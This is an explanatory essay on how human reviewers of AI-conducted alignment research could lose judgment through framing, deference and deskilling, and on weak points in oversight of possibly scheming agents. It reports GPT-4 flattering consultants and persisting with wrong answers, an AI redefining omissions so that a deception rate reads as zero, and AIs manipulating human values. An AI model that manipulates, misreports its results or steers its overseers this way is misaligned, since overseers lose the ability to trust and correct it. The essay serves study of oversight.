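# How long work with AI researchers could erode human reviewers' judgment, and how to guard against it

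## Human review of research done by AI

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including when nobody is watching. Much of the work involves writing code, running experiments on models, building tests for dishonesty or hidden aims, and attacking one's own systems to find weak points, while some of it is closer to philosophy. Now that AI systems can write code and run experiments, AI companies and outside researchers have proposed giving them a growing share of this work, with people reviewing the results. If people review it well, this could produce far more safety research than they could do alone. But their judgment could worsen over time, and they may then approve flawed work without noticing any change in themselves.

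"AI researcher" here means an AI system that does research, not a person who studies AI. A "reviewer" is a person who decides whether to accept an AI researcher's result and build on it.

The case for automating alignment research is mostly about time. In the fifth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on human labor, safety falls behind. Carlsmith therefore proposes first building AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and unaided humans might manage it even if they couldn't build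 a safe superintelligence.

### The staged plan

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sketch how such a research programme might run, drawing on proposals by Carlsmith and others. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and are critics of the plan, but their sketch is convenient because it makes each step explicit.

They treat AI development as a numbered series of agents, each more capable than the last. At stage N, many copies of Agent N work alongside human researchers on how to align the next model, Agent N+1. All of that work feeds into one final product, the overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability

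P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

where a scheming agent is one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the workforce that will assess Agent N+2. Agent 0 has to be free of scheming for any of this to work. After that, the hope is that the gap between neighbouring generations stays small enough for each agent to handle the research that its successor needs.

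The assessment can be a formal safety case, a risk report or even one person's considered judgment. It has to show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that of all the agents a programme rates 99% likely to be safe, about 99 in 100 should turn out safe. A programme that has lost its calibration can still report low risk, and to the people inside it, it looks the same as a calibrated programme that reports low risk.

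Bowkis and colleagues add in a footnote that if Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessment must also include an estimate of how likely it is that anyone can evaluate that research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of Agent N+2. As long as people do the evaluating, each round therefore includes a forecast of how good the reviewers will be in the next one.

People's role changes as the programme goes on. Early on, AI researchers optimise against safety metrics, generate test environments and monitor other models, while people set the targets, decide how far a laboratory result applies to the real world, and put the assessment together. Even then, the AI makes many small decisions. An AI that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present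 its findings.

Later, AI researchers invent new metrics and whole lines of research, and increasingly draft the overall safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues expect these drafts to look familiar at first, then to contain more and more concepts and structures that people do not know. The humans then have roughly the role of a funding body that reads reports on a grant.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that the programme could produce a convincing assessment containing serious errors that nobody has caught, partly because training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that people are worst at spotting. They set aside cases where a scheming agent sabotages the research, or where the programme fails to find a way to align the next agent and the failure is recognised.

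### Work with no clear test of success

The damage a poor reviewer can do depends on what else would catch the error. Carlsmith divides research by how people check it. Some work is measured by a number, such as how well a language model predicts text, and anyone can see whether the number has improved. Parts of alignment research can be checked this way. A team can measure how often a model flatters its users or cheats on a coding test, and try to lower these rates.

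In most empirical science, no single number measures the quality of the work. Scientists have to judge whether an experiment was well conducted, how to read the results and what to try next, and they can reasonably disagree. But their interpretations lead to predictions that further experiments can test. Mathematical proof provides a similar check where it applies. Carlsmith thinks that humans have a fairly strong record of judging this kind of work, and that a lot of alignment research is of this kind.

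The remaining kind of research is conceptual, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements persist for generations and the human record looks "pretty weak". Some alignment research is also conceptual, such as working out what could go wrong with a kind of AI that does not exist yet, or choosing an overall strategy.

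A tired or credulous reviewer of a mathematical proof does limited harm if a proof-checking program will reject the bad step anyway. In conceptual work, the reviewer's judgment is the only check, so nothing later in the process would reveal that it had drifted.

People disagree about how much conceptual work the plan needs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that reaching the halfway point mainly takes a great deal of empirical research like today's, and that automated empirical research could then help people get better at evaluating conceptual research. But Carlsmith grants that any safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different sources of evidence into one accurate judgment of risk. So even if every experiment in a round is easy to check, the overall safety assessment that ends each round is not.

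Bowkis and colleagues explain why combining safety results into an overall judgment is hard. Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI in a situation where it could do serious harm, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone must then decide what those results imply about the AI in real use. The results are also not fully independent. If copies of the same model ran ten studies using similar methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent studies, and deciding how much weaker takes judgment. Bowkis and colleagues class these decisions as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

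Many sciences have succeeded despite flawed human judgment because researchers could correct their mistakes through repeated testing and revision. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. A safety programme may not get the chance to correct its mistakes this way, since one overoptimistic assessment can put a misaligned AI into use before anyone finds the error.

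### Scalable oversight

The usual proposal for helping reviewers keep up is called scalable oversight, meaning any method that lets people judge work they could not judge alone or quickly enough. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) want auditors to test whether staff understand the AI-written work they approve. Their paper, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, gives two earlier definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the effective use of limited human oversight in training AI, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

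Researchers have proposed several techniques for this kind of review. In decomposition, people and AI systems split a hard evaluation into pieces small enough for a person to manage. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In distillation, developers train an AI to imitate the verdicts of a slow and expensive review process, then use that AI as a cheap component in the next process.

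Nobody knows how difficult research can get before these methods stop working. Carlsmith imagines a giant team of ordinary online gig workers trying to evaluate a new piece of string theory. They would probably fail even if the task were split up and they could listen to AI debaters. Carlsmith replies that reviewers at the halfway point face work at the level of top human experts, which seems substantially easier to evaluate than work far beyond it. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

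These methods also rely on a human reviewer, who decides which debater won or whether the answers to the parts of a decomposed problem together solve the whole problem. They generally work by giving that reviewer more AI-written argument to read.

### The assumption about reviewers

The staged plan therefore assumes that the people who judge the evidence on Agent 10 will judge as well as those who judged the evidence on Agent 1. By the time of Agent 10, the reviewers may have spent years reading the AI's reports in its vocabulary, finding it right most of the time, and doing less and less research themselves.

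Human review of AI research could become less reliable for two separate reasons. First, the research may get harder to evaluate, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, because more capable agents design more elaborate experiments. Even a reviewer whose judgment stayed steady would then fall behind, and scalable oversight tries to address this problem. Second, the reviewer's judgment may also get worse, and a method that amplifies human judgment will amplify worse judgment too. This decline can happen without any scheming by the AI. An honest AI with a good record might cause it more easily than a dishonest one, since people have less reason to stay on guard.

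The assumption matters as long as people have to approve or reject the research. It stops mattering only at what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good.

### How much of the research AI does by late 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company already delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The most specific figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. As of August, the company's model Claude "leads" about 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work, but does none of it with full autonomy.

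The word "leads" comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI. It means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". That human is effectively a reviewer, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the definition does not require the person to understand what they approve.

The 26% is a rough estimate. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, messages and documents. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of automation, so an AI estimated its own share of the work. The figure also describes AI development in general, and the share in alignment research could be higher or lower.

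IT之家 also reports, from the same publication, that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week for a closer look, and that about 50 of these, the ones with the highest priority, go to a human, or one in 2,000. The monitors check what the agents did, not whether the research was sound, so the ratio is weak evidence of the quality of scientific review. But it gives an idea of how little of the agents' activity humans can examine.

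OpenAI similarly says that its agents now do three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend for people to eventually read the results of experiments that AIs conducted and review the AIs' reports. This is close to the grant-funder role in the late stage of the plan.

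METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, and its findings suggest that the late stage has not arrived. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speedup. Most of that came from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Outsiders cannot examine much of the basis for these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

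These figures don't measure what has happened to the people, and the evidence on that is mostly testimony. Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that the people doing research are losing both "the ability and the will" to make model-driven work truly their own. Selsam adds that staff increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world", and admits to barely looking at raw code anymore. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

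Two people's impressions are weak evidence about a whole industry, and neither of them says that anyone approved a bad result. Selsam also writes that AI has dramatically accelerated coding, while interpreting ambiguous experiments remains a bottleneck. If so, people still do some of the work that most needs human judgment. But a reviewer needs both ability and will, and Selsam reports that both are declining.

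Expert review can still work, at least under good conditions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. There were only two cases, and because the reviewers accepted neither result, the test can't show how often they would reject sound work by mistake. They were also about as well placed as reviewers can be, because they knew the questions from their own research. The staged plan needs people who can review just as well after many rounds in which most of what they know about a question has come from the AI.

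Reviewers might lose their ability to judge AI research in three main ways. The first is framing: the question, vocabulary, comparisons and emphasis an AI uses to present a result may determine what reviewers look at before they begin to check it. The second is deference. After a long run of good results, reviewers may accept a finding because of who produced it instead of checking it. The third is deskilling. Reviewers may become unable to check at all, as experienced ones get out of practice and newer ones never learn to do the research that the AI does for them.

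## What counts as corrupted judgment, and what counts as learning

Years of work with an AI researcher will change any reviewer, and much of the change may be for the better. Reviewers pick up new statistical methods, stop making old mistakes and learn what good evidence about a model looks like, so a change of mind is not in itself a sign of damage.

Corrupted judgment here means a lasting change, caused by contact with the AI, that makes a reviewer worse at telling sound work from flawed work or more willing to approve flawed work. This can happen even if everything the AI reports is true.

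Being fooled once does not mean a reviewer's judgment has been corrupted. Suppose an AI researcher reports that a model has stopped lying, and the reviewer misses a bug that dropped half the transcripts from the test. The mistake may be serious, but if the reviewer would have been just as likely to miss the bug before working with the AI, their judgment hasn't changed.

Being persuaded by a good argument is not corruption either. A reviewer might believe that a model is honest because it passed an honesty test, until the AI researcher points out that the model's written reasoning mentions the test. The reviewer drops the belief and reads such tests more carefully from then on. The AI has caused a lasting change, but one that improves the reviewer's later verdicts. Ordinary learning also improves judgment, usually in smaller steps.

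A reviewer's verdicts may also change because the research is getting harder, so finding out whether the reviewer has changed requires comparing verdicts on equally difficult work.

### Ability and readiness to object

A reviewer who misses more flaws than before may have become less able to see them, or less willing to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s to study how people pick out faint signals, distinguishes between these two explanations.

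In this theory, each result strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Flawed results look more suspicious on average, but some look fine and some sound results look odd. The reviewer objects whenever the suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average flawed result and the average sound one, in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of result, then

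d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of flawed results that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound results that the reviewer flags. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0.

A reviewer who starts with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a d′ of 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.1. The table compares this starting point with two possible later states, using a batch of 100 results in which 20 are flawed.

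| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Threshold, in standard deviations above the average sound result | Flawed results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | 0.84 | 2 |
| More lenient | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 1.64 | 6 |
| Less able | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.84 | 6 |

The lenient reviewer can still tell good work from bad but has to be more suspicious before objecting. The less able reviewer objects at the same level of suspicion as before, but flawed results now look more like sound ones. Both accept three times as many flawed results as at the start, so the only way to tell which change took place is to compare their false-alarm rates, meaning how often they object to sound results.

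The lenient reviewer and the less able one need different remedies. The lenient reviewer could return to a 90% catch rate, with roughly the old false-alarm rate, by objecting more readily. The less able reviewer would have to reject about 47% of sound work to reach the same catch rate.

Leniency can also be reasonable. The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and how serious each kind of error is. If the original threshold suited a batch in which 20% of results were flawed, and the errors are as serious as before, the lenient threshold would suit a batch in which about 4% were. An AI researcher might improve that much. But a lenient reviewer finds fewer flaws and may conclude that fewer exist, so the evidence of improvement has to come from another source, such as independent replications. Missing a flaw also probably does more harm as the AI under assessment becomes more capable,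 which is a reason to object more. "Readier to pass flawed work" should therefore mean readier than the rate of flaws and the stakes justify.

### Corruption by accident and on purpose

In 2018 the computer scientist Wei Dai described two ways AI could corrupt human values, one accidental and one deliberate. Dai was writing about values in general, but much of the argument also applies to research review.

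Dai's argument about accidental corruption starts from a comparison with machine learning. An image classifier that works well on ordinary photographs can fail on photographs unlike those it trained on, a problem called distributional shift. It can also fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes chosen to make it fail. Dai saw no reason to think human values lack similar weak spots, and thought even a well-meaning AI could hit them. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or invent something more addictive than video games and social media. While trying to learn what people want, it might in effect search for cases where their sense of what they want breaks down. People might also ask it for moral arguments and get ones that are wrong but "extremely persuasive".

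The main worry for reviewers is probably that an AI researcher's training will find ways to get past their checks. If developers train it partly on whether reviewers accept its reports, training will strengthen whatever makes acceptance more likely. That includes good experiments, but also any way of writing that happens to keep reviewers from asking an awkward question. At first, a reviewer makes the same mistake repeatedly, failing to ask the question whenever a report is written that way. The reviewer's judgment is corrupted when they stop asking it about any report, however it is written.

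The deliberate kind arises in a world with many AIs, some of them misaligned and some working for other people. Their owners, or the AIs themselves, have an incentive to push everyone else's values in a convenient direction. Dai argued that attackers have the advantage because they can easily measure success: they check whether the target has accepted the new values. AIs can therefore learn manipulation readily. Training an AI to defend people is much harder, since nobody knows how to tell manipulation apart from useful information and discussion. A person could cut off all outside contact, but Dai thought this would badly harm the person's own moral development. (A milder version is low-bandwidth oversight, in which the overseer sees only small pieces of the AI's output.)

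The same imbalance exists in parts of a research programme. The programme records every acceptance, so developers already have the data to train an AI for acceptance. To train an AI to leave reviewers better at judging, they need results that they already know to be sound or flawed. For code and many experiments, they can produce these by planting errors, then measure whether the AI's explanations help reviewers find them. They rarely have such results for conceptual work, so Dai's argument is strongest there.

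Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they do and don't know, so they should be able to notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Shah expected quick intuitive value judgments to go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations, but saw no obvious reason to expect the same of careful reasoning.

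Dai replied that people might eventually reach correct judgments through explicit reasoning, given time and friendly people to discuss things with, but could often be wrong in the short or even medium run. Perhaps only a small fraction would ever get there. Dai granted that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai suggested that cults and conspiracy theories show humans already defeating this safeguard in other humans, and doubted that it would hold against a stronger optimiser. Shah agreed on balance, but pointed out that human reasoning has worked in environments very unlike those it evolved in, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they were trained on.

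Shah's point is most reassuring when unfamiliar concepts arrive suddenly, because a reviewer would notice a report full of them. But Bowkis and colleagues expect these concepts to build up gradually. Each report then resembles the previous one, and the reviewer may never feel confused enough to stop.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and thought that deliberating correctly was much harder than manipulating values. But Christiano doubted that the comparison with machine learning added much, because the available solutions look quite different for people. Dai answered that the comparison had changed how much to distrust human judgment. Dai had come to think that people are not generally sensible with some rare bugs, but sensible only within a small region with unclear boundaries and "a lot of bad behavior all around".

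In a related discussion, Shah hoped that supervisors could simply be trained out of such problems. Christiano distinguished between the people who help train an AI and the people it later serves. Christiano thought a solution was necessary for the first group, and expected it to combine training with ways of using people that tolerate their remaining faults, most of which nobody can remove. Reviewers in a research programme are in much the same position as the people who help train an AI. The three disagreed mostly about how often human judgment fails under this kind of pressure, and none of them had data on it.

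Another participant asked how a person's values could be wrong if those values are the only standard. Dai had no formal answer. This is mostly not a problem in empirical review, because whether an experiment has a bug doesn't depend on the reviewer's values. But it is still partly a problem in the overall safety assessment, where someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Three reviewers who are hard to classify

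Deciding whether a reviewer's judgment has become worse requires a standard, and the obvious ones disagree about some cases. Consider three imaginary reviewers.

Ana used to trust a popular test for hidden aims. An AI researcher showed her a correct argument that it misses some of them, and she now rejects results that depend on the test.

Ben catches nearly all flawed results when the AI helps him. Without it he does little better than chance.

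Mei has become more accurate since she began working with the AI, but her remaining mistakes are ones the AI also makes.

One standard compares a reviewer's judgment with what they would have thought without the AI. This counts Ana as corrupted, because without the AI she would still trust the bad test, and it would hold every reviewer to what they knew on their first day. It does reveal Ben's dependence, but that dependence is a loss of ability only if he could once do this work alone. The standard is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe what Mei would have thought if she had never worked with the AI. Colleagues who haven't worked with it could serve as a comparison, if they were similar to her to begin with.

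Asking what reviewers would endorse on reflection is another possible test, but a reviewer whose judgment has deteriorated has to use that same judgment to reflect. Ana passes, as she should. But Ben may be happy with his arrangement, much as people are happy to use a calculator, and Mei can't object to mistakes she can't see.

A possible improvement, adapted from Christiano's account of an idealised person, is to ask reviewers in advance which influences they would welcome. Shah had worried that idealised people, kept somewhere safe and familiar, would be poor judges of situations they had never been in. Christiano replied that they could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views, and Shah accepted this. Reviewers might welcome an argument they can check step by step, but not getting used to a conclusion through repetition. Ben might have said he wanted to stay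 able to work alone. Asking in advance would do little for Mei, though, because each step of her change may have looked like learning.

The most direct standard is how accurate a reviewer's later judgments are. Ana meets it, but whether Ben does depends on whether the test allows AI help. If he gets help from the AI he is supposed to check, or from a close copy, the same blind spot can affect both the work and the review, and his approval is then little evidence that the work is sound. So his unaided score matters even if his assisted score is excellent. Help from a tool with unrelated faults, such as a proof-checking program, is much less of a problem.

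Mei's case shows why a single accuracy score can mislead. Suppose the AI checks its own work before submitting it and misses 10 of every 100 flawed results, so only those 10 reach Mei. She used to catch 90% of flaws of every kind, so she would have caught nine of the 10. Today she would catch 95 if given all 100, but the five she would miss are all among the 10 that reach her. Her score on a general test has risen from 90% to 95%, while her catch rate on the flaws that reach her has fallen from 90% to 50%.

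Mei's judgment has got worse for the job she is doing. A useful measure of corruption is therefore how accurately a reviewer judges work of fixed difficulty without the AI's help, including work with the kinds of flaw the AI tends to miss. Much conceptual work has no known right answers to score against, but we can still ask whether the process that changed someone's mind was a good one.

### Comparing AI's influence with a deliberative poll

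*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) took this approach with political opinions. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind about it.

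Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans online, asked for their views on some of the proposals, and randomly assigned each person to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked three quarters of the participants to discuss the policies with the model and the rest to talk to it about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

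On average, opinions moved in directions similar to those in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for ordinary political issues (p = 0.02) and for questions about AI chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so merely chatting with an AI doesn't explain it.

But the conversations did not bring people closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had shrunk by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the deliberative polls. After the AI conversations it was essentially unchanged (+0.03, p = 0.71). The overall spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points, which was not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a political opponent would.

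A similar comparison might work for reviewers. A programme could give the same evidence to a group of experts who debate it among themselves, and see whether reviewers who discuss it with the AI change their views in the same way. But similar shifts can have different causes, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, and an AI that had found a true argument the experts missed would look like a bad influence. The organisers of a deliberative poll also have to choose what goes into the briefing materials. The study measured opinions right after one short conversation, so it can't show whether any change lasts, and a change must last to count as corruption.

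Hewitt and colleagues also found no reliable difference among the six models in how the conversations changed people's views, even though participants rated the models quite differently. This matters for Mei's problem because, if it also holds for research, reviewers who each consult a different company's model could still make similar mistakes.

### Why AI company staff expect more from AI

Judging a change in belief is harder still when nobody measured the belief beforehand. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions about AI's future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The gap could mean that daily work with AI makes people credulous about it, or that it makes them well informed.

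Part of the gap could come from the surveys themselves. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, reports that the staff figures come from an internal poll with 1,334 responses, while the public figures come from 10,980 members of an opt-in online panel. Only the public could answer "don't know", and the analysis left out the 12% to 21% who did, depending on the question. Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%, so leaving them out can't explain why the public figure is so far below the staff figure.

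Anthropic's staff are clearly more exposed to AI than the public. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. But this exposure also teaches staff in detail where the models succeed and fail, which the public doesn't know.

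Self-selection is a third explanation, since some staff may have held their views before they used the company's models. People who expect a lot from AI are presumably more likely to apply to an AI company, and the company then chooses among them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that every Anthropic candidate goes through a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price.

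The two groups largely agree about what AI can already do. This is weak evidence against the idea that exposure makes people credulous. Credulous staff would probably overrate today's models too, but today's abilities are easier to check than those of 2030. Public opinion also changes without anyone joining a lab. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that when pollsters repeated the question in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

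By 2030 it will be clear which group made the better forecast, but not why. Staff could turn out to be right because they had better information, or because people who were already right tended to join. Surveying new employees on their first day and again a year later would at least separate the views they arrived with from those they formed at work. To tell whether the views formed at work reflect knowledge or credulity, the survey would need questions with checkable answers, and the company would have to randomly vary how much its staff work with AI.

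## How an AI's framing can shape what reviewers see

Reviewers mostly learn about an experiment from a report whose writer has already decided what to include, what to call it and what to compare it with. Human scientists make these choices too, and nobody could write a readable report without them. But a reviewer who knows a field can usually imagine how a rival group would have presented the same data. That becomes harder when an AI researcher writes nearly everything the reviewer reads about a question.

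### Two true accounts of one test

Suppose an AI researcher runs a new model on 500 simulated office tasks, checks what the model tells its users, and finds no false statements. The report begins "no deception found in 500 runs". It could just as truthfully have begun "we can't exclude a deception rate of up to about 0.6% in these settings, and we tested no others".

The 0.6% comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for tests in which the thing you are looking for never turns up. If the model deceives in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no deception in n runs is

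(1 − p)^n

Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the highest rate that survives is

p ≈ 3/n

Three deceptions in 500 runs is a rate of 0.6%. If users gave the model 100,000 such tasks a day, that rate would mean 600 deceptions a day.

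Even the 0.6% limit assumes that the test catches every deception. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 1.2%. If the 500 runs are 50 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model behaves the same way in every repeat, there are only 50 independent observations and the limit is about 6%. A reviewer who reads "up to 0.6%" has a reason to ask about these things, while one who reads "no deception found" may only ask whether 500 runs is a lot.

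The choice of words also matters. Suppose that in 15 of the 500 runs, the model left a failed check out of its summary. If the AI researcher counts only false statements as deception and files the omissions under "incomplete reporting", the deception rate is zero. Counting the omissions would make it 3%. The report might list all 15 in an appendix, but the reviewer would have to question the definition to see why they matter.

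The choice of comparison also affects how reviewers see the result. If the previous model made false statements in 10 of 500 runs, the new result looks like clear progress. But if the developer has promised a rate below one in 10,000, the test can't show that the model meets it, because that would take about 30,000 runs without a false statement.

A busy reviewer will probably check the claims on the page. They might rerun the code, recount the false statements, and find everything correct. They are less likely to check a definition or comparison that nobody wrote down, especially if they see the AI's answer first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review earlier research on anchoring, which found that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

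So far the reviewer has only missed something in one report, but later reports will probably use the same definition. If the reviewer eventually commissions a new test and doesn't think to include omissions, they have adopted the AI's framing. This counts as corruption of judgment because the change has outlasted the report that caused it.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

No experiment has followed reviewers through this process, but several have tested parts of it on other people. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues asked about 2,500 people to write a short essay on a contested question. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI autocomplete assistant that the researchers had secretly tuned to favour one side. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and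 voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up closer to its position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale. Johnson's *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing* notes that even people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions shifted. When asked, people whose views had shifted were no more likely than others to say the assistant had swayed them. Telling people the assistant was biased, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

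The result for people who rejected every suggestion is the most relevant to framing. The assistant kept showing them one side's points while they were working out what to say, rather than giving them a finished argument to evaluate. This may have affected what came to mind.

However, the researchers measured opinions on public issues soon after one writing session, and many participants may not have had a settled view beforehand. A reviewer has data to look at, and questions about whether an experiment worked have right and wrong answers. It is still discouraging that the warnings failed, because telling reviewers to watch out for framing would be the easiest way to protect them.

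### Bias that grows with contact

Glickman and Sharot (2024) did use tasks with right answers in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In experiments with 1,401 people in total, they tested whether a biased AI changes how people judge things on their own.

In each trial of the main experiment, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. A first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it exaggerated the bias, answering "more sad" 65% of the time.

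A new group of 50 people then worked with the network. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, their initial answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the sixth and last. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for that set of faces, so they had learned to judge faces in a more biased way rather than simply copying the network.

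People who worked with a human partner showed no such drift. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the network was another person, the bias still grew, but only to 55.3%. So people learned the bias partly because the network's answers were consistent and partly because they believed an AI had given them.

In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points. The two effects were equally large relative to participants' starting points, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. If reviewers are similar, those who have picked up an AI's mistakes may sincerely report that it hasn't affected them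 much.

This is also some of the best evidence that contact with AI can improve judgment. People learned from whatever the algorithm did, so a reviewer who works with an accurate AI researcher may become more accurate. But the reviewer may also become less accurate on the kinds of result that the AI consistently gets wrong.

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the changes last. A half-second look at a crowd of faces also leaves no time to reason, so it calls for the kind of quick judgment that worried Rohin Shah. Reviewers can spend days on a result, but they often choose what to examine based on a quick sense that something looks odd, and that sense could drift in the same way.

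### Asking the AI about its own work

A reviewer who suspects that a report is one-sided can question the AI that wrote it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Kellogg, Randazzo and colleagues, describes what happened when consultants tried to check GPT-4's answers in an experiment with Boston Consulting Group. The 72 consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 prompts.

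GPT-4 tended to defend its original recommendation, even when it was wrong. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, it first responded to a consultant's doubts with more statistics that supported its conclusion. If the consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but did not change its answer. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant.

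GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may concede more readily. The logs also show how it argued, but they don't establish that the consultants' judgment got worse. Still, the consultants were professionals trying to check the work, which makes the study closer to research review than most studies of persuasion. It also shows a practical problem with questioning the AI about its work. Each answer gives the reviewer more material chosen by the AI, when they need evidence from elsewhere. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat.

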